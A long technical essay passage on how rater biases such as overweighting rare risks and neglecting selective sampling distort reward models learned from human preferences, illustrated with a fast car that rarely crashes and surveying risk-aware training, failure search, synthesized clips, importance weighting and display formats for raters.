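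The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles this way in 1947 to define utility. They proved that if a person's choices obey four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then outcomes can be given numerical values such that the person always chooses a gamble with the highest average value. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says RLHF relies on this result to justify a single reward score, but argues that the axioms mostly don't hold for raters. Their preferences drift over time, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular when the choices are complex.

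Overweighting rare harms adds another error. A rater with the decision weights from the previous section gives a stated 1% risk a weight of 0.040 and finds the two cars equally good when a crash costs about 23. A learner that uses 1% as the weight will infer a cost of 99, more than four times the true value.

The error grows when the rater switches at a smaller probability:

| True cost of a crash | Switching point of a rater who weighs the odds correctly | Switching point of a rater who overweights rare harms | Cost that the learner infers from the second rater |
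|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 50 | 1 in 51 | About 1 in 300 | About 300 |
| 200 | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 2,200 | About 2,200 |

The lower rows use Tversky and Kahneman's formula at probabilities far below the range they considered reliable, so these rows show the direction of the error better than its size.

If the true penalty for a crash is 50 but the reward model learns a penalty of 300, the trained policy won't drive fast whenever the risk of a crash is above about 1 in 300, even though driving fast would be worthwhile up to a risk of 1 in 51.

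### Telling severity from overweighting

At the switching point, the weighted benefit equals the weighted harm:

w(1 − p) × benefit = w(p) × cost of a crash

The label depends on the product of the weight and the loss, so a larger weight has the same effect on the label as a larger loss. One rater may weigh a 1% risk correctly and put the loss from a crash at 99, while another overweights the risk and puts the loss at 23. Both switch preference at a 1% risk, so more labels on the same question can't distinguish them.

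Changing the question helps a little. Suppose the fast car now saves twice as much time. If this doubles the benefit, the first rater will switch at a risk of 2.0% and the second at about 2.6%. But a learner that assumes correct weighting can still fit the 2.6% by setting the second rater's value for the larger time saving at 2.65 times that for the smaller one. To rule that out, the developer has to know in advance how the value of a time saving grows with its size, or ask a different kind of question.

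Tung and colleagues' prospect-theory learner estimated the reward and the weighting together, but it had the correct form of the synthetic raters' weighting function built in. A developer using human raters would have to guess the form.

Wakker and Deneffe propose the tradeoff method, which removes the weights from the calculation. Each question compares two risky options, and the probability of the bad outcome is the same in all of them. Suppose a pedestrian may step into the road. Car A suffers $100 of damage if that happens and otherwise arrives at the usual time. Car B suffers more damage if that happens but otherwise arrives early. The developer raises the damage to car B until the rater finds the two cars equally good, perhaps at $600. The developer then sets the damage to car A at $600 and repeats the question, and the rater now finds the cars equally good when the damage to car B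 is $1,300.

In each question, the extra damage exactly offsets the same chance of the same early arrival:

w(pedestrian) × [u(100) − u(600)] = w(no pedestrian) × [u(early) − u(usual)]

w(pedestrian) × [u(600) − u(1,300)] = w(no pedestrian) × [u(early) − u(usual)]

Here u is the value of an outcome to the rater. Both lines have the same right-hand side and the same weight on the left, so the step from $100 to $600 must matter as much to the rater as the step from $600 to $1,300. This holds no matter how badly the rater misjudges the chance of a pedestrian. The developer does not need to state a probability, as long as the rater has the same event in mind throughout.

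More questions of this kind produce a scale of equal steps, which the developer can use to measure the weight a rater gives a stated probability. If a rater thinks a 1% chance of losing 100 steps is as bad as losing 4 steps for certain, the rater gives the 1% a weight of 0.04, and the learner can use that weight to interpret the driving labels. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) offer another way to measure a person's weights without assuming a particular formula.

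These questions are demanding for raters who normally spend a few seconds on a pair of clips. Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the tradeoff method needs more questions and more complicated gambles than the older methods. Each answer also determines the next question, so an early mistake affects later answers. The scale in the example measures repair bills, while the developer may want to know about injuries.

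Weights measured with money may not apply to injuries either. Wakker and Deneffe used their method to study choices about money and length of life. In the length-of-life experiment, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations. People were more cautious about years of life than about money, and the difference seemed to come from larger departures from expected utility, not from how they valued additional years. So a correction based on repair bills could be too small for a label about a pedestrian's death.

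A developer without time for such interviews could correct every rater's answers with the same formula. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, derived corrections of this kind from prospect theory. The probability-equivalent method and a similar method that varies the sure outcome normally give conflicting utilities, but the corrections removed the conflict in their experiment.

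However, a standard correction can mislead the learner when it doesn't fit the rater. If a rater weighs a 1% risk correctly and assigns a crash a penalty of 99, a learner that assumes a weight of 0.040 will infer a penalty of 23. The trained policy would then drive fast at crash risks of up to 1 in 24. Since some people ignore small stated risks while others greatly overweight them, applying one correction to a whole group of raters will underestimate the penalty for some and overestimate it for others.

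### Making the policy more cautious

Another line of research keeps the same labels but changes the policy's training objective. Standard training maximizes the average score. Many risk-aware methods instead maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average score over the worst runs, such as the worst 5%.

The table applies this to the fast car. The cautious car always scores 0, so the policy drives fast when the fast car's score is positive. The fitted score of −3.4 comes from the 100 crash labels in the earlier example, with λ at 1.

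| Crash score in the reward model | Average over all runs | Average over the worst 5% | Average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 (true cost is 200) | −1.01 | −39.2 | −200 |
| −50 (true cost is 50) | +0.49 | −9.2 | −50 |
| −3.4 (fitted to 100 crash labels) | +0.96 | +0.1 | −3.4 |
| 0 (no crash in the labels) | +0.99 | +0.8 | 0 |
| +1 (no crash in the labels, scored like other fast runs) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

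If the policy looks only at the worst 1% of runs, the developer no longer needs to know the size of the loss. The policy rejects the fast car as long as the reward model scores a crash below a usual arrival, and the reward model can learn that order from single-run labels if they include crashes. But the policy would also reject the fast car if the worst outcome were a scratched bumper, because the developer has decided in advance that no gain in speed is worth a 1% chance of anything worse than a usual arrival.

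The last two rows show the limit of this approach. If no rater saw a crash, the reward model does not give the worst runs low scores, so averaging over them does not train the policy to slow down. A reward on actions has the same weakness even when raters did see crashes, because it gives "drive fast" 4.6 on every run, including the worst 1%.

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, change the objective in this way but keep the usual label, a choice between two whole runs. Their algorithm can apply the cautious measure once to a run's total reward or, as the more conservative option, at every step. They prove that its choices approach the best possible ones as it collects more labels. For the step-by-step version, their formula implies that if the rarest situation a policy can reach is 100 times rarer, the algorithm needs about 100 times as many runs. They show that this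 is unavoidable in some cases.

Their guarantee also depends on raters making informative mistakes. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, so under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula a rater would choose the worst possible run over the best one 27% of the time. An algorithm can learn a lot about severity from errors that frequent. Human raters would almost never choose a crash over a safe arrival, so their labels would not contain that information. The experiments did not test this because they used simulated preferences.

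Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) also change the reward model in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. Their method, UA-PbRL, gives each run a range of possible rewards, which is wider when raters have compared fewer similar runs. The policy then maximizes CVaR, so it avoids behavior that the labels barely cover.

In one simulated maze, a policy trained with UA-PbRL spent an average of 5 steps per run in the risky area, compared with 121 for standard preference learning, and earned about the same reward. In a task with a four-legged robot, it earned slightly less reward on average but did much better in its worst 10% of runs. The experiments favored the method, though, because the researchers made movement in the risky areas random, so runs through them varied more and each kind of run received fewer comparisons. They also generated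 the preferences partly from the number of risky steps, so the labels already contained information about risk.

On real roads, rare behavior is not necessarily dangerous. UA-PbRL would apply as much caution to a harmless detour that raters seldom saw as to a maneuver that is rare because it usually kills someone. It would also assign low uncertainty to ordinary fast driving, since raters have compared thousands of such runs, and would therefore miss a fault in those runs that gives no sign before it causes a crash.

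Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a different kind of distribution, which represents disagreement caused by hidden context and does not narrow as labels accumulate. They tested it on labels for a chatbot's responses, half from raters asked to judge helpfulness and half from raters asked to judge harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking responses by the lowest 1% of each distribution reduced this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

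That worked because half the raters had been looking for harm, so harmful responses produced a lot of disagreement. The driving labels contain much less disagreement. One version of the method fits a bell curve to each option. If the cautious car's curve has no spread, a 99% win rate for the fast car puts the fast car's mean 2.33 standard deviations above the cautious car's score. The fast car's 1st percentile then equals the cautious car's score, so a policy that ranks the cars by 1st percentile ranks them equally, whether a crash lowers the score by 50 or 200.

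Recent work on language models has mostly addressed the final stage of training. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds a step-by-step risk measure to a method that trains the policy directly on preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to the scores from an existing reward model and does not change how developers collect the labels or fit that model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) combines caution with protection against corrupted labels. But a label that favors a fast car after a safe run is not corrupted, because the rater correctly judged what was on the screen.

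If the labels come only from trips without the failure, none of these objectives can distinguish the sound braking program from the faulty one, because the two programs' runs get identical scores. If the failure occurs during training, the reward model will score it by how closely it resembles runs that raters have judged. The closest match may be one where the car didn't brake because the road was clear.

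## Choosing which runs raters see

At least one rater must see a failure, or something close to it, before a reward model can learn from labels that the failure is bad. Developers can wait for failures to turn up in random samples, or they can choose runs so that raters see more failures.

| Method | What it needs | What raters see | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The current policy and somewhere to run it | Typical behavior, at its true frequency | Most harms too rare to turn up in the runs shown |
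| Selection by disagreement | A pool of recorded runs and several reward models | Runs that the models judge differently | Harms missing from the pool, or that every model misjudges in the same way |
| Failure search | A test environment and a way to predict failures | Actual failures of the policy | Failures that the predictor or the environment does not cover |
| Synthesis | A learned simulator | Invented behavior, including disasters | Dangers that the simulator leaves out or raters do not recognize |

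### Random sampling and disagreement

Once a policy rarely fails, finding a failure by random sampling takes a very large number of runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The typical trained policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall, which is more than its entire training took. When the researchers tested 50 versions of a policy saved at different points in training, 36 never fell in the random tests, so these tests could not show which of the 36 was safest.

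Many preference learning methods instead select the pairs whose predicted labels are most uncertain. The most common method is ensemble disagreement, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). Christiano and colleagues also used it. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels and has each one predict the winner of every candidate pair. Raters then see the pairs with the most varied predictions.

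Suppose the pool holds 10,000 runs of the fast car, about 100 of which end in a crash. A random selection of 500 would include about five crashes. A selection of 500 based on model disagreement could include all 100 if the models disagree about crashes. But if a braking fault occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the pool doesn't contain it. Even if it does, the models may all score that run as normal driving, and then nothing will flag it.

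*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with another uncertainty-based method while training language models on preferences. The method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the model's implied reward. It gave little or no improvement in win rates and took about 20 times as long per round, but it did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability. AI models supplied the labels and the tests did not measure rare harms, so the method might still find catastrophes that random selection misses, although it does not select for harm specifically.

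### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues did look for harm specifically. A good policy fails too rarely for a network to learn what causes its failures, so they used data from earlier versions of the same policy, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a network on this data to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the final policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

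The search took a median of 5 episodes to find a collision in a driving simulator, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. When the reduction was calculated separately for each policy, the median was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was simpler and often worked well too, but one humanoid policy had learned to handle all of those conditions and could still fall in others.

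The search assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. The overflowing counter in the braking program breaks that assumption. Earlier versions of the car would contain the same counter and fail just as rarely, so they would provide no extra examples. The starting conditions would also have to include the counter's state, which nobody would think to vary unless they already suspected the counter.

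More recent work tries to find a wider range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a generative model to produce errors in what a car observes, then simulates the resulting drives. It measures how many drives end in a collision, how well they match the most common real failures, and how much of the full variety of failures they cover. Variety matters for labeling because a generator could produce a collision every time by repeating the same crash, and raters would learn nothing about other kinds of crashes.

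*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. Failures in a simulator often don't happen on the real system. The method corrects the simulator's predictions with a small number of tests on the target system and favors scenarios unlike those already tested. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active methods. However, a scenario counts as a failure only if its average safety score is bad enough, so a junction where the car usually drives perfectly but kills someone once in a thousand attempts might not count.

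These are all testing methods, and none of the three studies showed the failures to raters. A developer would still have to turn any failures found this way into labels.

### Synthesizing behavior for raters to judge

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applied the search to reward learning. Its method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator from recorded behavior. It then generates four kinds of runs in that simulator: runs that make the reward models disagree, runs with high predicted reward, runs with low predicted reward, and runs that differ from anything already labeled. High-reward runs can expose bad behavior that the models wrongly rate highly, and low-reward runs add disasters to the data. A user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the models train on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

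Each invented run τ maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J measures how well the run serves its purpose, p is how likely the run is under the simulator, and λ sets the weight on realism.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it afterwards. The ReQueST reward model identified 100% of unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that showed only real runs from the training environment identified none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The test favored ReQueST, because Reddy and colleagues used simulated users and deliberately put the trap where ordinary runs would rarely reach it. The result also required setting λ = 0, which removes the penalty for unrealistic runs, whereas fully realistic runs worked best in a car-racing game.

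In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours labeling simulated clips by drawing a curve that showed how good each moment was. They judged 500 clips of random behavior, then 200 clips that the software had optimized for very high or very low predicted reward.

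The finished agent typically collected two apples. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning collected all three but fell at least 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by contractors exploring the platform. When the researchers removed every unsafe run from the simulator's data and collected new labels, the agent was about as safe as before. Raters could therefore teach the agent to avoid the edge without seeing a fall, because they could see when it got close.

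Some dangers come without that kind of warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, which goes from safe to unsafe the moment it lets go. They also assume that people can recognize an unsafe state, which isn't true of the silent braking fault. Clips of random behavior had a sampling problem too, since only about 10 of the 500 showed the agent eating an apple. When the researchers replaced the curves with good, unsafe and neutral labels, the agent barely managed to collect an apple.

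*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimizer with a person. In its method, DROPJ, a user drives a car around a learned simulator for five minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times. The software then cuts pairs of clips from those drives for labeling. By comparison, ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip.

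For each of 500 pairs, the labeler said whether each clip was safe and gave a preference only if both were. A safe clip paired with an unsafe one got a label of 1, and the preferred clip of two safe ones got 0.75. The car trained on these labels drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on plain preferences, but it also covered less of the track. The safety gain no longer held once more than about 15% of the safety-related labels were wrong. A person driving the car will also stage only the accidents they think of.

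Neither method learns from raters how bad a disaster is. Reddy and colleagues assigned a fixed reward to every unsafe state, and Kazantzidis and colleagues chose the label strengths. A developer using either method would still have to decide whether the penalty for a crash should be 50 or 200.

Learned simulators can also produce impossible behavior. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes through walls in a simulated maze. A rater who wants it to reach the exit quickly may prefer that run and so reward the simulator's mistake. *RENEW* proposes asking people which run is physically plausible and using their answers to correct the simulator.

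### Correcting for oversampled crashes

Suppose a developer uses one of these methods to make half of the displayed fast runs end in a crash, although only 1% do on the road. Raters would then see a crash in 5,000 of 10,000 comparisons with the cautious car.

A reward on outcomes needs no correction for this, because raters still rank the three outcomes in the same order and crashes still occur at their true rate during policy training. The extra labels add little information about how bad a crash is. With the same penalty on large scores as before (λ = 1), increasing the number of crash labels from 100 to 5,000 lowers the fitted crash score only from −3.4 to −6.6.

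A reward on actions does need a correction, because the developer's choice of clips determines the score. The fast car now wins half of its comparisons, so its fitted advantage falls from 4.6 to 0. If 80% of the displayed runs ended in a crash, the advantage would be −1.4.

The standard correction is an importance weight:

weight = true probability / display probability

The fit then multiplies each label's contribution by its weight.

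| Fast car's run | True probability | Display probability | Weight | Labels | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives early | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Crashes | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 5,000 | 100 |

The weighted counts match those from random sampling, so the fitted advantage returns to 4.6, which was already wrong whether a crash is valued at −50 or −200. Weighting does work if raters assign a number to each outcome. If they value an early arrival at +1, the weighted average is the correct +0.49 when a crash is −50, or −1.01 when it is −200.

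Weighting has a cost in precision. For a question unrelated to crashes, such as how much raters like a smooth ride, the 10,000 weighted labels are worth about

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) ≈ 5,100

equally weighted ones. For the average value of the fast car, though, oversampling is a large gain. When a crash costs 200, random sampling would need about 45 times as many runs to estimate that average equally well, because it depends so heavily on rare crashes.

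The gain can disappear if the search favors one kind of crash. Suppose two kinds each occur in 0.5% of runs, but one makes up almost half of the clips shown and the other appears once in 10,000 clips. Their weights are about 0.01 and 50, so one label on the rarely shown kind counts as much as 5,000 on the other. If a kind never appears, weighting can't correct for its absence. Uesato and colleagues note that their own weighted estimates of failure rates also become very unstable when the search rarely finds some failures.

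The developer also has to know the true probability. If the car really crashes in 3% of runs and a crash costs 50, driving fast is worth −0.53 on average, but weights based on 1% would still give +0.49. Using failure search, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. That is still too coarse for the driving example, where an error of about a factor of two can reverse the choice. Synthesized runs may have no true probability, since some of them could never happen.

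### What weights cannot correct

Importance weighting assumes that a rater would give the same label to the same pair regardless of what else they were shown. That may not hold after a rater has watched hundreds of crashes. A rater who judges decisions and takes the displayed crash rate as the real one will think that the fast car crashes half the time. If a crash carries a penalty of 50, driving fast then has an expected value of −24.5, and the rater will reject the fast car even after watching it arrive safely.

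Weights change how much a label counts but cannot change the label itself. If raters start rejecting the fast car in a quarter of the pairs in which it arrives early, the weighted advantage drops from 4.6 to about 1.1, and each altered label counts nearly double because safe runs have a weight of 1.98. Altered labels can also distort a reward on outcomes. If most raters start rejecting safe fast runs, the model will score an early arrival below a usual one.

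People tend to take selective samples at face value. *Beware of samples!* argues that they cannot correct for how a sample came about. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested this with urns in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, each with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed participants every red ball but only about a tenth of the blue ones. Participants who didn't know balls were being hidden guessed 60% in 56.6% of their guesses, though that answer should have been correct only about a third of the time. They grew more confident over the rounds, even as their samples became too red to fit any of the three possible urns.

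Oversampling may also change what raters consider dangerous. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews two opposite effects of making targets rare. People who get feedback on each answer or know that targets are rare become reluctant to report one. People who have neither may widen the category instead. In one experiment, people started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. Raters usually get no feedback, so showing them many crashes might narrow the category and make a skid near a cliff look harmless. The widening effect is less consistent than the reluctance, and nobody seems to have tested it with preference labels.

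These habits can outlast the display that caused them. Lyu and colleagues had 12 novices look for abnormal blood cells, with feedback, while the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. The novices became reluctant to call a cell abnormal, and they stayed reluctant in the next block, where half the cells were abnormal again but they got no feedback. Raters who move from a project with many crashes to an ordinary one might likewise keep the standards they formed there.

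### Keeping raters' impressions accurate

The easiest remedy is to tell raters about the oversampling, but the wording seems to matter a great deal. López-Pérez and colleagues told a second group that they would see only some of the draws, and this group still chose 60% in 53.1% of guesses. When a third group learned the exact rule, the share fell to 31.3%, close to the correct one-third. For the fast car, the equivalent would be "we show every crash and 1 in 99 of the safe runs", which produces an even split between crashes and safe runs. Developers can't give such a simple rule when they choose runs by disagreement or make them up.

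Raters who know the true rate may still not use it. The urn participants only had to guess a proportion, whereas raters have to apply one while watching clips. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment in which Lau and Huang varied both the stated and the actual frequency of targets in a visual search. Errors followed the actual frequency, though participants may not have believed the instructions. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier blood-cell study in which stating the rate did shift judgments. General warnings have mostly not worked well, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports that even explicit reminders did not stop repeated arguments from swaying people.

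Matched pairs show the same situation with and without the failure, such as two clips that are identical except that the car brakes for a pedestrian in only one. This makes the reason for the label clear and suits a reward on outcomes. But a pair can't train a reward on actions if both clips come from the same decision to drive fast, because the two scores cancel out. The closest existing method is *PRIMT* (2025), in which a language model edits a few steps of a run to make it worse, so that the reward model can attribute the preference to those steps. *PRIMT* uses feedback from AI models, and no published study appears to have tested whether matched pairs keep human raters from overestimating how often failures happen.

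A fixed panel shows failures at their exact frequency, for example 99 safe runs and one crash. A random batch of the same size often contains no crash, or more than one. Because raters judge the whole panel, their labels suit a reward function defined on actions and can reflect both how often the car crashes and how bad a crash is. Gambling experiments, such as Barron and Ursino's with boxes of 100 balls, have also shown people outcomes at their exact frequencies, with mixed results, but no published study appears to have tried panels in reward learning.

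Panels also take longer to watch: at two seconds per clip, 100 runs take more than three minutes, compared with a few seconds for an ordinary pair. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs would need a panel more than five hours long. For harms that rare, a developer could show oversampled failures to one group of raters and use their labels to train a reward on outcomes. The developer would then keep those raters off any task that depends on judging how often the car crashes.

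## Displays that combine runs, probabilities and guided questions

A panel that shows every outcome at its true frequency takes too long to watch when the harm is very rare. A shorter option is to show a small sample of runs next to the stated odds, so that a rater watches 20 runs of the fast car and also reads that it crashes in 1% of runs. The rater then learns about the crash that most samples leave out, and seeing the safe runs might keep the rater from giving the 1% too much weight.

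Whether the two errors cancel depends on how much raters rely on each source. Suppose the weight a rater gives to a crash is a weighted average of the 4% that prospect theory predicts for a stated 1% and the crash rate in the runs. For the 82% of raters who see no crash in 20 runs, that weight is 4% multiplied by the text's share of the average. They label both versions of the driving example correctly if the weight is between about 0.5% and 2%, which requires the text's share to be between 12% and 49%. If the share is smaller, they accept the fast car even when the loss from a crash is 200, and if it is larger, they reject the car even when the loss is 50. The other 18% have seen a crash rate of at least 5%, so they reject the car in both versions.

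A rater who trusts the stated 1% crash probability shouldn't average it with the crash rate in the sampled runs. If the 1% comes from 300 crashes in 30,000 test runs, 20 more runs without a crash lower it only to 0.9993%. Sampled runs can show how the car drives and what a crash looks like, but a few of them add almost no information about how often it crashes.

### Simulated experience beside a description

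Simulated outcomes seem to help most when people find the description hard to interpret. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) call experience "kind" when it is a valid guide to the odds and "wicked" when it misleads. In their first experiment, people with varying statistical knowledge answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without watching simulated outcomes one after another. In the second, people made investment decisions based on a regression analysis (a statistical estimate of how one quantity depends on others). After watching simulations, even people with little statistical knowledge made accurate inferences in both experiments, and many preferred this format.

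This could be useful in the delivery robot example. Few raters would work out that one accident in a thousand trips can mean a 45% risk per month, but a rater who clicks through 20 simulated months would see an accident in about nine of them. It is less likely to help with the fast car, because "crashes in 1% of runs" needs no arithmetic and a sample of 20 single runs would be misleading, since it would usually contain no crash.

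A developer could therefore simulate a unit large enough for the harm to be common, such as a fleet's whole day of driving. The braking fault occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, so a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would have at least one failure on 63% of days. A rater who watches summaries of simulated days would soon see both the fault and the time the fleet saved. However, Hogarth and Soyer tested accuracy on problems with known answers, and nobody seems to have tried fleet summaries in preference labeling.

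Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, compared numerical descriptions, sampled outcomes, graphs, and a "risk tool" that combined them. Participants divided money between a risky fund and a risk-free one, and those who used the risk tool put more into the risky fund on average. In later experiments with repeated investment periods, people who had only read a description took several periods to reach allocations similar to those of people who had seen simulations. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2019) turned the allocation task into an interactive demonstration in *Experiences and descriptions of financial uncertainty*.

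Taking more risk helps only people who were too cautious. The same shift among raters would correct some labels when the crash penalty is 50 and make others wrong when it is 200. Fund returns also vary between draws, so even a few draws give some idea of the risk, but a fund that loses everything one year in a thousand would look safe in the same display.

Hypothetical outcome plots animate the same idea, showing a series of frames that each contain one draw from a distribution. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared these plots with error bars and with violin plots, which draw the shape of a distribution. People who watched the animation made much more accurate judgments about two or three varying quantities at once, such as how reliably one exceeds another. For most questions about a single quantity, accuracy was similar with all three displays.

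The result is encouraging because preference labeling also compares two uncertain things. But the frames are random draws, so an animation of 100 fast-car trips, which lasts 50 seconds at two frames a second, has a 37% chance of showing no crash. Any crash that does appear is on screen for half a second. The developer could force exactly one crash into every 100 frames, which would make the animation a fast version of a frequency-matched panel.

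### When runs override the stated odds

Labeling jobs are long, and repeated experience can outweigh a description that people have already read. In the known-odds experiment that Erev reports, the share of participants who risked a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 to avoid a sure loss of 1 rose from 49% to 65% after five rounds of feedback. The gamble and the sure loss have the same average value, so neither choice was a mistake. But there is a 77% chance that five rounds include no large loss, so most participants had probably learned only that the gamble had gone well so far.

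People in that experiment split almost evenly even before the feedback began, so they weren't very afraid of the rare loss to begin with. Erev contrasts this with a one-off hypothetical question from Kahneman and Tversky, in which only 20% preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a sure loss of 5. No one has shown that a few safe rounds would reverse a preference that strong.

Erev's explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one and choose what worked best then. This makes sense when the odds may be changing, as they often are in preference labeling. A crash rate measured last week describes last week's policy, so raters who give more weight to recent clips may be right to suspect that the rate is out of date. But 20 safe runs are too few to show whether the policy now crashes in 0.1% of runs or still crashes in 1%.

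The order in which raters get the information may also matter. *Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) suggests that a warning may have little effect on people who have already encountered a danger many times without harm, while people with no experience of it may react too strongly. If a rater's reaction to the 1% fades in this way during a job, reward model training will still use the early and late labels as evidence about the same preference.

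Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2024), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, cite several other studies in which people who had both descriptions and experience of every option also relied mostly on their experience. But they also cite work by Garcia and colleagues that found the opposite in a different setup, where people first learned about some options from feedback and then chose between one of those and a new, described option. In that setup, people gave too little weight to what they had learned.

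People might make more deliberate use of the frequencies they saw if they learned the payoffs only after sampling. Tiede and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Fox and colleagues in which people drew colored cards and learned what each color was worth only after they finished drawing, so they had to recall how often each color had come up in order to choose. They took about as much risk as people who had read the odds, while people who knew the values from the start behaved differently.

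A labeling project couldn't copy this design directly, because raters who watch a crash know that it is bad. It could ask raters to count the crashes before they choose, but this may not change their choices, since Barron and Ursino's participants kept gambling even though they overestimated the chance of a loss. Counting also can't help the 82% of raters whose 20 runs contained no crash.

### Pairs in different formats

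A developer may have video of one policy and only test statistics for another. If raters watch a run of the first and read the odds for the second, the difference in format alone can make them prefer one policy.

Suppose two identical cars each crash in 1% of runs. A rater watches one run of the first car and reads that the second "arrives early on 99% of trips, crashes on 1%". In 99 pairs out of 100, the run ends in an early arrival. A rater who takes both displays at face value will prefer a certain early arrival to a 99% chance of one, so the first car will win 99% of comparisons. A reward on actions would then score the first car 4.6 points above the second.

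Tiede and colleagues studied mixed pairs in two experiments, one with 219 students and the other with 248 people online. One group read the odds of both gambles, another sampled from both, and a third read the odds of one and sampled from the other. In the third group, it hardly mattered whether the rarest event was in the gamble people read about or the one they sampled. In the first experiment, people chose as if they overweighted that event in 51% of trials when they had read about it and 53% when they could sample it. In the second, they did so in 53% of trials in both cases.

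Tiede and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the outcomes people had actually seen. In the mixed group, the fitted weights for the described and sampled gambles didn't differ reliably, and people had no general preference for either format. The researchers think people convert the two gambles to a common mental form to make them easier to compare.

This is reassuring about how people treat the information they have, but the participants collected far more of it than a rater gets. They typically drew 19 outcomes from the sampled gamble in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Most of the problems also had two risky options, where gaps tend to be small. When Tiede and colleagues simulated smaller samples, the gap in mixed pairs grew from 1.5 percentage points with 20 draws to 4.9 with five. Their gambles didn't focus on very rare events, and a sample of 19 runs would miss a crash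 that happens in 1% of runs 83% of the time.

Two studies used pairs much like the identical cars. In an experiment by Ert and Trautmann that Tiede and colleagues describe, people read the odds of one gamble and sampled from another with the same odds. The more likely the prize was, the more often they chose the sampled gamble. We would expect this if they gave rare prizes more weight when reading the odds than when sampling, though the analysis didn't account for the outcomes each person had drawn.

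*Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* found a different pattern with matched probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. People trying to make gains generally preferred the option they had learned about from experience, while people trying to limit losses preferred the described one. A rater choosing the less harmful policy might therefore favor the one with written odds. This would work against the filmed car's advantage, but there's no reason to expect the two effects to be equal. Showing both policies in the same format avoids the problem.

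### Computed scores, training and wording

A developer can try to change how raters judge the risk instead of how a display presents it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in their delivery game. They wanted some raters to judge paths by partial return (the total reward along the path) and others by regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best available). In each experiment, they compared these raters' labels with a control group's.

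| What the researchers changed | Raters per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the computed score beside each path | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained raters in the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained raters in one game, then collected labels in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |
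| Reworded the question in a game with chance events | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

The displayed score had a clear effect, which suggests that raters would also notice a crash rate printed beside a clip. But the score combined everything that mattered into one number, and computing it required knowing the true reward. A crash rate can be measured by testing alone, though raters still have to weigh it against the time saved.

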